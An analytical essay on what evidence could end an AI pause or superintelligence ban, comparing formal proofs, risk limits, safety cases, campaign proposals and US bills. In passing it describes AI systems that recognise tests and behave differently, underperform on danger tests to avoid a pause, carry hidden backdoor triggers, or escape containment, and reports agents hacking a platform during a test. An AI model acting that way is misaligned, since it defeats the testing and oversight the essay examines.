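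Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it and what they do next, so the world model would have to contain those facts. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A measurable substitute might match our judgements in normal conditions but diverge from them once a powerful system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also calls defining safety "particularly challenging", since the word can mean different things in a hospital and on a battlefield.

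Andrew Dickson makes the fullest case against proofs about the physical world in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal methods on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs guaranteed that the program would follow its design, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer running the program wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so a perfect proof about the code would leave the other four-fifths.

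Proving safety is harder still in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only jobs that come with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the some 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the proposal requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

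A commenter on Dickson's post called this partly a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The correction is fair, and such machines would be valuable. But the example supports the critics on the point that matters for a ban. A guarantee about listed pathogens doesn't cover new ones, and a superintelligence is dangerous largely because it could find ways to cause harm that nobody has listed.

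Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer to the claim that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity would itself need an accurate model of the world, so if the danger is real, good enough models must be possible. They add that any other method of making AI safe also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. They can both be right, because an accurate model inside a dangerous AI would not help people who couldn't safely get at it or tell whether it was accurate.

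### What AI-written proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing code that met a specification and proving that it did. People had done both for seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with what the two called "gargantuan effort". They predicted that AI would take over the work, and it largely has. AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs, including proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

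The change has already redirected Safeguarded AI, a major programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up under David Dalrymple to put guaranteed-safe methods into practice. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI with the skills the programme's tools required. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the selection of that team because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of those skills anyway. ARIA put the money into better tools for checking and organising proofs instead. The leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and similar systems.

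*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also forecasts that AI coding agents may now make verification practical for much of the software that AI companies depend on. In the past, few engineers could use verification tools. A proof could show, for example, that an AI agent can reach only approved computers. This would help with containment, and a regulator could reasonably demand it, but it would not show that the agent's advice was honest or that its plans were harmless.

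Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve the specification problem, and makes it more important. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand and audit. If a specification omits some kind of harm, an AI can be proven to meet it and still cause that harm. Ammann also writes that proofs about a neural network controlling a power grid may be intractable, and proposes certificates that an AI would find and a small trusted program would check. Engineers know the physical laws of a power grid well, but nobody has comparable laws for how a whole society would react to a superintelligence.

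The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

Dickson had predicted that advanced AI would not help enough with modelling the world until it was too late, because an AI capable of doing the work would already be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this problem when writing proofs. They would train a system only on mathematics and computer science, and let it act only on a proof checker. Such a system could write proofs during a pause without learning much about the outside world. People would still need other help to model the world and decide what counts as harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research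 agenda, concluded that formal methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Progress since then has mostly been in writing proofs, so Barnett's doubt about strict proof still looks reasonable for a general system, though less so for the software around it.

### Keeping the risk below a set number

Russell wants governments to set a maximum risk and make developers show that their systems fall below it. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell's example is nuclear power, where people accept a meltdown risk of one in a million a year. For human extinction, Russell suggests one in 100 million. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he gives the nuclear figure as one in ten million and puts the acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion.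 NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world* reports that he has also urged governments to set a separate limit for each type of consequence.

Several people who run AI companies have given risk estimates far above these limits. The 2025 article quotes Google's Sundar Pichai as putting the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm at 10%, Elon Musk at 20% and Dario Amodei at 25%. The comparison is rough, because catastrophic harm is broader than extinction and these estimates aren't annual rates. Even so, a 10% risk would have to fall by a factor of ten million to reach one in 100 million.

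Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful system escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test, he put the chance of a runaway reaction destroying the world at slightly less than one in three million, according to the technology site dev.ua, and the test went ahead. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He wants companies to produce a percentage because "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that several companies applying an agreed method would create political pressure for safety rules.

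A number makes the exit condition definite, so long as somebody can measure the risk. The most direct way is repeated testing. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If this chance is below 5%, a clean run is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than *p*. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean trials. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If it were possible to test for extinction, showing that a system met Russell's limit of one in 100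 million would take about 300 million clean trials.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a looser version of this reasoning when they say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. By the calculation above, we can have only about 63% confidence in that claim, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still drive a million miles without failing about 37% of the time.

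Computers can run the three million trials in parallel. If each trial lasted a day, one copy of an AI would take more than 8,000 years, but 10,000 copies would take 300 days. Developers could also reduce the number of trials by using backup systems. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts, and fail independently, both will fail together only once in a million. Roughly 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure would then replace three million trials of the pair. But two safeguards built on similar AI models may miss the same problems, in which case both would fail together much more often than once in a million.

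How often people use the system also matters. A system that fails once in a million tasks and performs a million tasks a day would fail about once a day. That might be tolerable for a wrong medical code but not for an escape from a data centre, so a regulator would need different limits for different failures, as Russell suggests.

Three million clean trials are evidence of a low failure rate in ordinary use only if the tests are enough like ordinary use that the system behaves the same way in both. An AI that was trying to escape, and could tell when it was being tested, would behave perfectly through any number of trials and fail afterwards. Developers and outside evaluators have recently found that leading models can often recognise a test, and that some behave differently when they do.

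Tests can mislead even without any such motive. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They also note that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model and use cryptography to make it very hard for testers to detect unless they already knew the trigger. Conditions can also change after testing. A self-driving car might pass every test, then become less safe because human drivers grow more aggressive around it. A superintelligence would probably change its surroundings far more than a car does.

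Nobody can count extinctions over repeated trials, so a figure for that risk has to come from theory. Compton could attempt his calculation because physicists understood a good deal about nuclear reactions before they detonated a bomb. No theory of similar quality predicts what goals an AI will acquire in training or what it would do with more power. The estimates in circulation are mostly informed opinion, and they range from Pichai's 10% to Tegmark's 90%. For now, therefore, a numerical limit does not avoid the charge. A developer could meet the limit for many ordinary failures, but nobody yet has a measurement of the risk of losing control to compare with it. Better science could change that, so this obstacle is different in kind from Turing's.

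### Persuading experts with a safety case

Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case. The case begins with a claim about one system in one setting, such as "this model, running in this data centre under these monitors, will not copy itself to outside computers". Its writers break the claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and state their assumptions. Reviewers then look for dangers the writers missed and steps where the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The case can include proofs and failure rates where they exist, and experts use their judgement to connect them.

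For advanced AI, the argument usually takes one of a few forms. Developers can argue that the model cannot cause the harm in question, and support this with tests of its abilities. They can argue that safeguards would stop it even if it tried, and hire people to attack them to test this. Or they can argue that it would not try, which requires evidence about its goals.

Current safety cases argue mainly that a model lacks the ability to cause harm or that safeguards would prevent it, and they can be quite convincing for a particular model and use. They don't extend to superintelligence, which would by definition have the ability and would be better at finding flaws in the safeguards than the people who designed them. The remaining argument is that the system would not try to cause harm. The evidence for this is the weakest, because researchers still can't reliably determine a model's intentions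 from its inner workings.

Dalrymple and colleagues think a convincing case for safety needs numbers, which they say can come from theory or experiment. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the physics better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Bridges became safe enough that people could cross them without worrying, even though nobody proved that any bridge would stand in every possible circumstance. However, engineers learned partly from the collapses, and a society that lost control of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

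Ammann points out that an outside party judging a developer's proof also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use. A company could submit a careful case for one version of a model and then run an altered one, or withhold details as trade secrets. Cryptographic methods might let a regulator check a certificate without seeing the secrets, but Ammann says they need more work before they suit systems of this size.

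Experts can accept a safety case without strict proof, which fits Mowshowitz's preferred standard of acceptable risk. He wants the risk of extinction or lasting loss of control to be "very low", and adds "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He would weigh that risk against the large losses from not building superintelligence. The length of the ban would then depend heavily on how much risk counts as acceptable. Someone who accepted Bostrom's arithmetic, which counts the people who die during the wait, would let a developer go ahead at a far higher risk than Russell would.

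Mowshowitz's standard does not require certainty, but Barnett's reason for doubt still applies. If reviewers could not rule out that an AI was hiding its intentions, they could not honestly call the risk very low. They would need a way to tell a trustworthy system from one that was pretending, with only a small chance of error. No theorem shows that such a method is impossible, and researchers might find one in five years or in fifty.

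## The evidence campaigners say would end a pause

Researchers might one day learn to tell a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending. Campaigners who want a pause until then have to say what evidence would convince them to end it, and several have published such a condition. To answer the charge that the pause is a permanent ban in disguise, a condition must describe evidence that somebody could produce and that people outside the campaign could recognise. If only the campaigners could interpret the condition, they could keep refusing indefinitely to end the pause, even if they never meant to.

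### PauseAI's proof and its consensus

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* addresses Bostrom's worry that concern about AI could grow until all work on it became taboo or illegal. To avoid this, PauseAI proposes stating clearly when development should resume, which it says is "when building provably safe AI becomes possible".

The same page also sets a looser condition, that the pause should last until there is a "good enough consensus" that people can build aligned AIs of any level of ability, and until institutions exist to do it carefully and democratically. The two conditions could be met years apart. Experts might agree that a method works without having a proof, as engineers do about bridges, or someone might prove that a system meets its specification while experts still disagree about what the specification left out. PauseAI does not say which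 condition would end the pause.

An outsider could check some of this. A small program can verify a proof, although people would still have to judge the specification, and a survey could show how many researchers agree. But PauseAI doesn't say how large a majority would be enough, or whose opinion counts. It is much more exact about what the ban would cover: general models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and models likely to surpass GPT-4. This difference is understandable, because counting operations is far easier than measuring safety. But a company could still work out exactly when it had broken the rule and not when it had earned permission to continue.

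The looser condition is stricter than it looks, because a method that worked only up to a certain level of ability would not satisfy it. The condition could also become harder to meet during the pause as chips improve. If the price-performance of AI chips kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, chips would offer 16 times as much performance for the price after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. PauseAI wants to halt the relevant hardware improvements too, and says development should not restart unless people know how to build safe AI with whatever hardware exists by then.

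PauseAI would let regulators approve certain training runs during the pause, which would avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Researchers could learn from bigger systems whose safety they could assure, and each approved run would supply evidence about the next. This is probably the most practical part of PauseAI's answer, but PauseAI gives no test for approving a run.

### MIRI's four conditions

MIRI's technical governance team proposes a much longer halt, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The halt would last until development can proceed safely, "potentially decades". Countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is below what companies were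 already using in early 2025.

Scher and colleagues say that the details of an exit are open to debate, but that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- an alignment research field with a record, going back years, of solving the problems it takes on
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

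Outsiders could judge the research record fairly well by comparing researchers' claims with what later happened. But the record would come from existing models and new ones below the limit. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, at a point where humanity could not recover from a failure. By their reasoning, even a perfect record with weaker systems would be weak evidence about advanced ones. Experts would have to use theory to extend the results to advanced systems before they could reach the consensus in the second condition.

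The other two conditions concern institutions, and inspectors could check whether those institutions exist. Governments could also set up the monitored project during the ban, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may want to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability before ending a pause. This makes their proposal more vulnerable to the charge that it is a permanent ban in disguise, because no government has ever solved unemployment and a leader who disliked AI could always say that more remained to be done. But they write "solve or mitigate", and a government could plausibly show that it had mitigated job losses.

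The plan is also much more detailed about maintaining the halt than about ending it. One appendix explains how inspectors could find hidden chips using sales records, satellite images and electricity use. Another lists six stages, ending with "Safe implementation of superintelligence". The only entry for that stage is that the world puts its solutions into practice and keeps its safety and coordination mechanisms. MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account of the agreement, omits the four conditions and says only that the halt would provide "breathing room" for research and preparation.

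Scher and colleagues also describe a way the ban could end without any of their conditions being met. If leaders suspected that a covert project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it, the ban would end too early, the opposite of what critics predict.

### ControlAI's twenty years

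ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. In the first, countries adopt laws and build institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international bodies make those measures stable. The third is for building "transformative AI under human control" on better scientific foundations.

The 20-year figure is how long the measures are meant to last, not a sunset clause, and elsewhere the plan's summary refers to "at least 20 years". The summary does not say what would happen if researchers solved the safety problem in year five or had made no progress by year twenty.

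The closest thing to an exit condition is a goal for the third phase, a "robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the science of measurement). Such a science could produce evidence that outsiders could check. If scientists could predict an AI's abilities from its design, other people could build small systems to test the predictions. But the summary sets no standard for how accurate the predictions must be. It also leaves unclear whether transformative AI under human control would ever include superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the report a plan for humanity "to survive superintelligence", which could mean either building it safely or never building it.

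The charge is therefore fairer against this summary than against PauseAI or MIRI. The summary includes a minimum length for the ban on superintelligence and a research programme, but no finding that would lift the ban.

### Aguirre's independent authority

In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, published a condition that works more like a licence. Marcus (2026) quotes it with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers could keep making narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before developing anything that combined more intelligence, generality and autonomy, they would have to "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that there was sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

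PauseAI and MIRI want the whole field to reach a certain state of knowledge, which no company can bring about alone. Aguirre's condition applies to particular systems, so one developer could meet it for one system while everyone else remained under the ban. Outsiders would know this had happened because the authority would announce its decision. To judge whether the decision was right, they would also need to see the evidence, which Aguirre's wording does not require anyone to publish.

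The wording also doesn't specify how much assurance is enough, so "high" could mean Russell's one chance in 100 million or something far looser. Read literally, it requires the developer to show alignment as well as control. The framework in *Safety Cases* (2024) includes arguments from inability, control or trustworthiness and, for much more powerful systems, an appeal to the judgement of credible AI advisers. A developer with an excellent argument from control might satisfy reviewers using that framework but fail Aguirre's test because nobody could yet verify the system's goals.

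Three weeks later Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called for licences that make companies "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe, both pre-development and pre-release". A guarantee is closer to strict proof than high assurance is. Giving one before development is harder still, since nobody can test a system that does not exist. The developer would have to rely on theory or on smaller systems, which leaves the same gap that weakens MIRI's research record. Aguirre also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, without giving a condition for ending it. Although he was writing a press statement rather than a law, the stricter version is the one he addressed to governments.

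| Proposal | Who could meet the condition | What outsiders could check | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | The research field | A proof, or a survey of experts | Which of the two counts, and how many experts must agree |
| 2025 Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public together | Surveys and polls | The share needed in each, and who declares it |
| Scher and colleagues | The research field and governments | The research record and the new institutions | How long a record, and which social problems count |
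| *A Narrow Path* | Nobody, for superintelligence | Predictions of what an AI can do | Whether superintelligence is ever allowed |
| Aguirre, early September wording | A single developer | The authority's decision | "High assurance" and "sufficient" |

Of these, Aguirre's early September wording is the best answer to the charge. An authority could fill in its blanks by choosing and publishing a required level of assurance, as drug and reactor regulators do. No authority could do this for "provably safe" in the strict sense, because of the limits on what mathematics can establish about the world. PauseAI's "good enough consensus" and MIRI's list fall in between. Both describe conditions that could be met, but a scientist could not work out from either one, in advance, how much evidence would be enough.

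### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

Some of MIRI's critics also want governments to slow AI down, but by a different route. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

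Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would locate about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans and set vast numbers of copies to work on alignment. People would hand over some powers to AI, such as control of nuclear weapons, only when they were very certain that it was aligned.

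Supporters of this gradual build-up say that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. Besides objecting to its short list of conditions, they argue that the agreement would slow the practical safety research that could satisfy any such list, because much of that research involves experiments on capable models. A halt that denies researchers those models might last a very long time even if nobody intends it to.

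Defenders of the agreement reply that Plan A hardly has more of an exit plan than MIRI does. They say the agreement creates a governing body that can change the rules and judge safety cases once developers produce credible ones. They argue that any more specific criteria written today would come from people who know less than the eventual judges. Defenders also deny that research would stop. If a government laboratory needed a large experiment to make progress, it could petition the governing body, which could ask independent researchers whether the experiment was necessary and then commission a data centre. MIRI does say that the agreement's technical body could authorise specialised training runs, including some for narrow safety purposes.

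One supporter of Plan A answered that once a governing body started approving new systems, it would in effect be running Plan A. The supporter agreed that nobody should build more capable AI without a credible safety case, but thought a case based on control was enough. The supporter also thought people could already say something useful about which kinds of safety case might work. Some defenders of MIRI accept that the two plans end up similar. They think the main difference is whether the agreement treats large safety experiments as routine or as exceptions.

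The defenders are right about the last step of Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten, building superintelligence would require an alignment plan that will "provably work", a higher bar than the one for trusting human-level systems. If those human-level systems said they needed until 2100 to be really sure, people should give them until 2100. This is PauseAI's strict condition, with AI advisers helping to decide when somebody has met it. Outsiders would find the advisers' verdict even harder to check than that of a panel of human experts.

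Plan A is much more specific about the earlier stage. The data centres would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from rival companies and countries would watch one another, while human teams kept attacking the defences. Researchers would also create some deliberately misaligned AIs under strict control to study their behaviour. Inspectors can measure connection speeds and count how often the attackers succeed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that full transparency would put this evidence in front of academics, independent researchers and the public, not just company insiders. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence.

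The claim that anything more specific would be invented is only partly right. A precise threshold for superintelligence, written today, would probably be wrong, and developers might learn to meet it without making anything safer. But MIRI could describe the safety case that its governing body should accept for systems slightly above the limit, since safety arguments based on control already exist. Without such a description, researchers don't know what to aim for, and a governing body that preferred to wait would never have to explain why a particular case had failed.

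Scher and colleagues at MIRI don't want to take that step because Plan A depends on AIs that are clever enough to do the hard parts of alignment research and still safe to use, and they doubt that such AIs will exist. They think the first human-level systems may not solve the problem quickly, stronger ones would be more dangerous, and either might be impossible to control. They call relying on this plan "an irresponsible gamble". A commenter quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* went further, arguing that with millions of genius-level agents at work, people would lose control within a few years, whatever the regulations.

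A gradual build-up could also make the final pause easier to break. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that companies and countries would accumulate computing power throughout the 2030s, and that companies would publish new algorithms, including those the governing consortium considered too dangerous to use. A defector could apply all the banned techniques at once and might have superintelligence within a week. Plan A would produce safety evidence sooner than MIRI's halt, but its pause could collapse before the evidence was complete.

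### Needing decades, or possibly needing them

A LessWrong reader accused MIRI's researchers of blurring the claim that the world needs to halt AI development for decades with the claim that it might need to. The difference matters a great deal to the charge that a conditional pause is a permanent ban in disguise. A ban that has to last decades would continue even if convincing evidence arrived in the third year. If decades are only a possibility, governments should build an agreement that can last that long and lift it as soon as the evidence arrives.

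Scher and colleagues mostly make the second claim. They argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the world should prepare for a long pause in case it needs one, and they write that leaders could later decide that a shorter one was acceptable. Elsewhere, however, they drop the condition and describe "halting for decades" as a necessary part of the plan that readers may find extreme. They also think that leaders would want "at least years" to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentration of power, even if somebody solved alignment quickly. Critics can reasonably read these passages as a demand for decades, but the argument that Scher and colleagues give supports only preparing for a pause that long.

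Even a sincere search for evidence could take decades. Suppose that in each year of a halt, researchers have a 5% chance of finding what the exit condition requires. The chance that they are still looking after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which falls to one half after about 13.5 years and is still 36% after 20. If restrictions on research cut the yearly chance to 2.5%, the chance that they are still looking takes about 27 years to fall to one half, and is 60% after 20 years. Nobody knows the true figures, but the supporters of Plan A worry about this kind of effect.

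They worry all the more because they don't expect an agreement to last. According to a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the scenario's own modelling puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50%. If the deal began around 2029, that is roughly 6% a year. If researchers had a 5% chance each year of finding the evidence, they would find it before the deal failed a little under half the time. With a 2.5% chance, they would do so less than a third of the time. On these assumptions, if safety research slows, the deal is more likely to break down with the problem unsolved than to become a permanent ban.

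This sum leaves out MIRI's main objection, that the stronger AIs used to speed up the research might themselves cause the catastrophe. If they added even a few percentage points of risk each year, the faster route could be worse. So the two camps disagree about what should end a pause largely because they disagree about how dangerous human-level AI would be.

### Smarter people as another way out

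Both camps also consider a second route, enhancing human intelligence. PauseAI says that if nobody can assure the safety of larger systems and alignment research stalls, people could still try to increase their own intelligence with other technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares place their main hope in enhanced researchers. Supporters of Plan A would also turn to enhancement if control failed, and one of them has expressed sympathy for pausing until enhancement succeeds.

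One attraction of enhancement as an exit condition is that outsiders could see it happen. Society would know whether it had produced people who did far better than today's best scientists on hard problems, and those people could build up a record in fields where mistakes are easy to detect. But their existence would not show that any AI was safe. They would still have to solve the problem, and then everybody else would have to decide whether to believe them. It would help if they wrote a proof for a specification that ordinary people could understand. If they offered a judgement that nobody else could follow, the public would be in much the same position as with Plan A's AI advisers.

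Enhancement would also be slow. If it worked by selecting or editing embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need at least twenty years to grow up and train. A country that made enhancement the only way to end its pause would be choosing a ban of several decades, whatever happened in AI research in the meantime. Enhancement is a better answer to the charge that a pause is a disguised permanent ban when it is a fallback, because it lets campaigners say what they would do if the technical research never succeeded.

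It also bears on how much people would lose under a very long ban. In a 2023 debate among AI safety researchers, one contributor argued that an indefinite pause would not end technological progress, because human enhancement and whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) could continue it. Someone who expects large benefits from those technologies has less reason to worry about a long pause on AI, though people who are ill or old now would not live to see those benefits.

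### Pausing only when a danger appears

The same contributor wanted developers to have to pause only once a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests. One example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and survive on other computers without help. A company would have to pause once its model could do, say, 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability, and could resume when it had shown enough evidence that the danger would not arise. The contributor called this a "conditional pause", but "triggered pause" is clearer, because "conditional" here refers mainly to the condition that starts the pause.

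Its supporters think it would give researchers more time to work with powerful models before the pause began. They also think people would find it easier to support, since few would defend building a system that had just failed a danger test, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. The contributor also expected visible evidence of danger to make governments willing to pause for longer.

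A triggered pause still has an exit condition and still puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer has less to prove. Because a particular danger sets off the pause, the developer can respond with a safety case about that danger. Showing that a model cannot copy itself out of a data centre is much easier than showing that it is aligned however powerful it becomes. For dangers of this kind, a triggered pause answers the charge of being a permanent ban better than any of the campaigners' conditions, because both sides would know what had gone wrong and how to tell if it had been fixed.

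Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a trigger might fire too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would need more intrusive measures to control how people use it, in addition to a ban on training. AI chips would also spread more widely during the delay and become harder to track. An AI that wanted to avoid a pause might deliberately do badly on the test, and the trigger would then never fire.

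Timing is also a difficulty. A supporter of a moratorium pointed out in the same 2023 debate that countries take years to negotiate a treaty, so they would have to begin long before the trigger fired. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute mentioned the incident when it published Aguirre's statement. A trigger based on breaking into another company's computers would presumably have fired then, but no treaty specified who had to stop or what they would have to show before starting again.

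## Who could lift a ban, and what happens if they do nothing

An exit condition cannot end a ban by itself. Someone with authority has to decide whether developers have met it, and the law needs a default, a rule for what happens if no one decides. The default differs from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It applies when the decision-maker never rules on the evidence, perhaps because of a vacancy, a deadlock or a wish to avoid blame.

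American drug law has used both possible defaults for what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a 1938 law, a manufacturer had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the evidence and kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing this more than a year later, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

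AI companies have promised conditional pauses of their own, but they decide for themselves whether the conditions are met. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. Under such promises, work continues unless the company decides to stop. The senator's office complained in September 2026 that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises.

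Campaigners and legislators want somebody else to decide when to lift a ban, but they disagree about who. One bill sponsored by Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would leave the decision to Congress. Another, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar, would tie the end of a pause to the work of a new government department. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would rely on an international coalition. A legislature could also add a sunset clause, which would end the ban without anybody's approval.

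| Design | Who must act to end the ban | What they must decide | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Congress and the president | To pass a law that ends it | It continues |
| Pause on advanced AI in the Sanders-Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Rules for developers, once it has its staff | It continues |
| Agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | That AI can proceed without the main risks | It continues |
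| Sunset clause | Nobody | Nothing | It ends |

### A moratorium that only another law can end

Sanders introduced the data centre bill in March 2026. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed laws that met several conditions. The laws would have to require federal officials to review AI products before release and approve only those that were safe and effective. They would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and ensure that new data centres created union jobs without raising anyone's electricity bills or harming the environment. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

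None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, and Congress could in principle put all of it into one law. But the condition on jobs is as open-ended as MIRI's condition on unemployment, so opponents of lifting the moratorium could argue for years that any draft law fell short.

The list of conditions has little legal effect. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later one could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. If it met all of them but left out the closing clause, construction would remain illegal. The list is mainly a public record of what the sponsors want in return for ending the moratorium.

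The moratorium would therefore end the same way as an openly permanent ban, by an Act of Congress. That takes a majority in each chamber and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Under the Senate's usual rules, 41 of the 100 senators can also block most bills, so a minority that favored the moratorium could keep it in place. The charge that this is a permanent ban in disguise is largely fair as a description of how the law would work.

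Calling the pause a permanent ban in disguise is less fair to the sponsors' stated purpose. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that they wanted to buy time for strong federal rules. At the launch, Sanders said he feared that Congress was "totally unprepared" for the changes AI was already bringing. Yet he would rely on Congress to recognise when the country was ready.

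The moratorium would also cost less than a permanent ban on AI, because companies could keep training and selling models with the data centres they already had. The bill would bar American companies from exporting computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. A foreign parliament could therefore end the restriction on its own country by passing such laws, even if Congress never acted.

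### A pause that ends when a department is ready

Sanders and Casar introduced their second bill on 23 September 2026. Its pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

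The general pause would therefore end without anybody proving that an AI system was safe. The government would only have to hire people and write rules, which governments do all the time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, though mostly by absorbing existing agencies. There is no existing AI department to absorb, but a few years would probably be enough to set one up if the president and Congress wanted it to succeed.

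"Fully staffed" is an awkward test because large departments nearly always have vacancies. The president would nominate the department's head, the Senate would have to confirm the choice, and Congress would have to provide the money. Any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. But this would also give AI companies an unusual reason to want a working regulator. Normally, an industry that dislikes its regulator can benefit when politicians leave it understaffed, but under this bill the pause would continue until the department had enough people to do its job.

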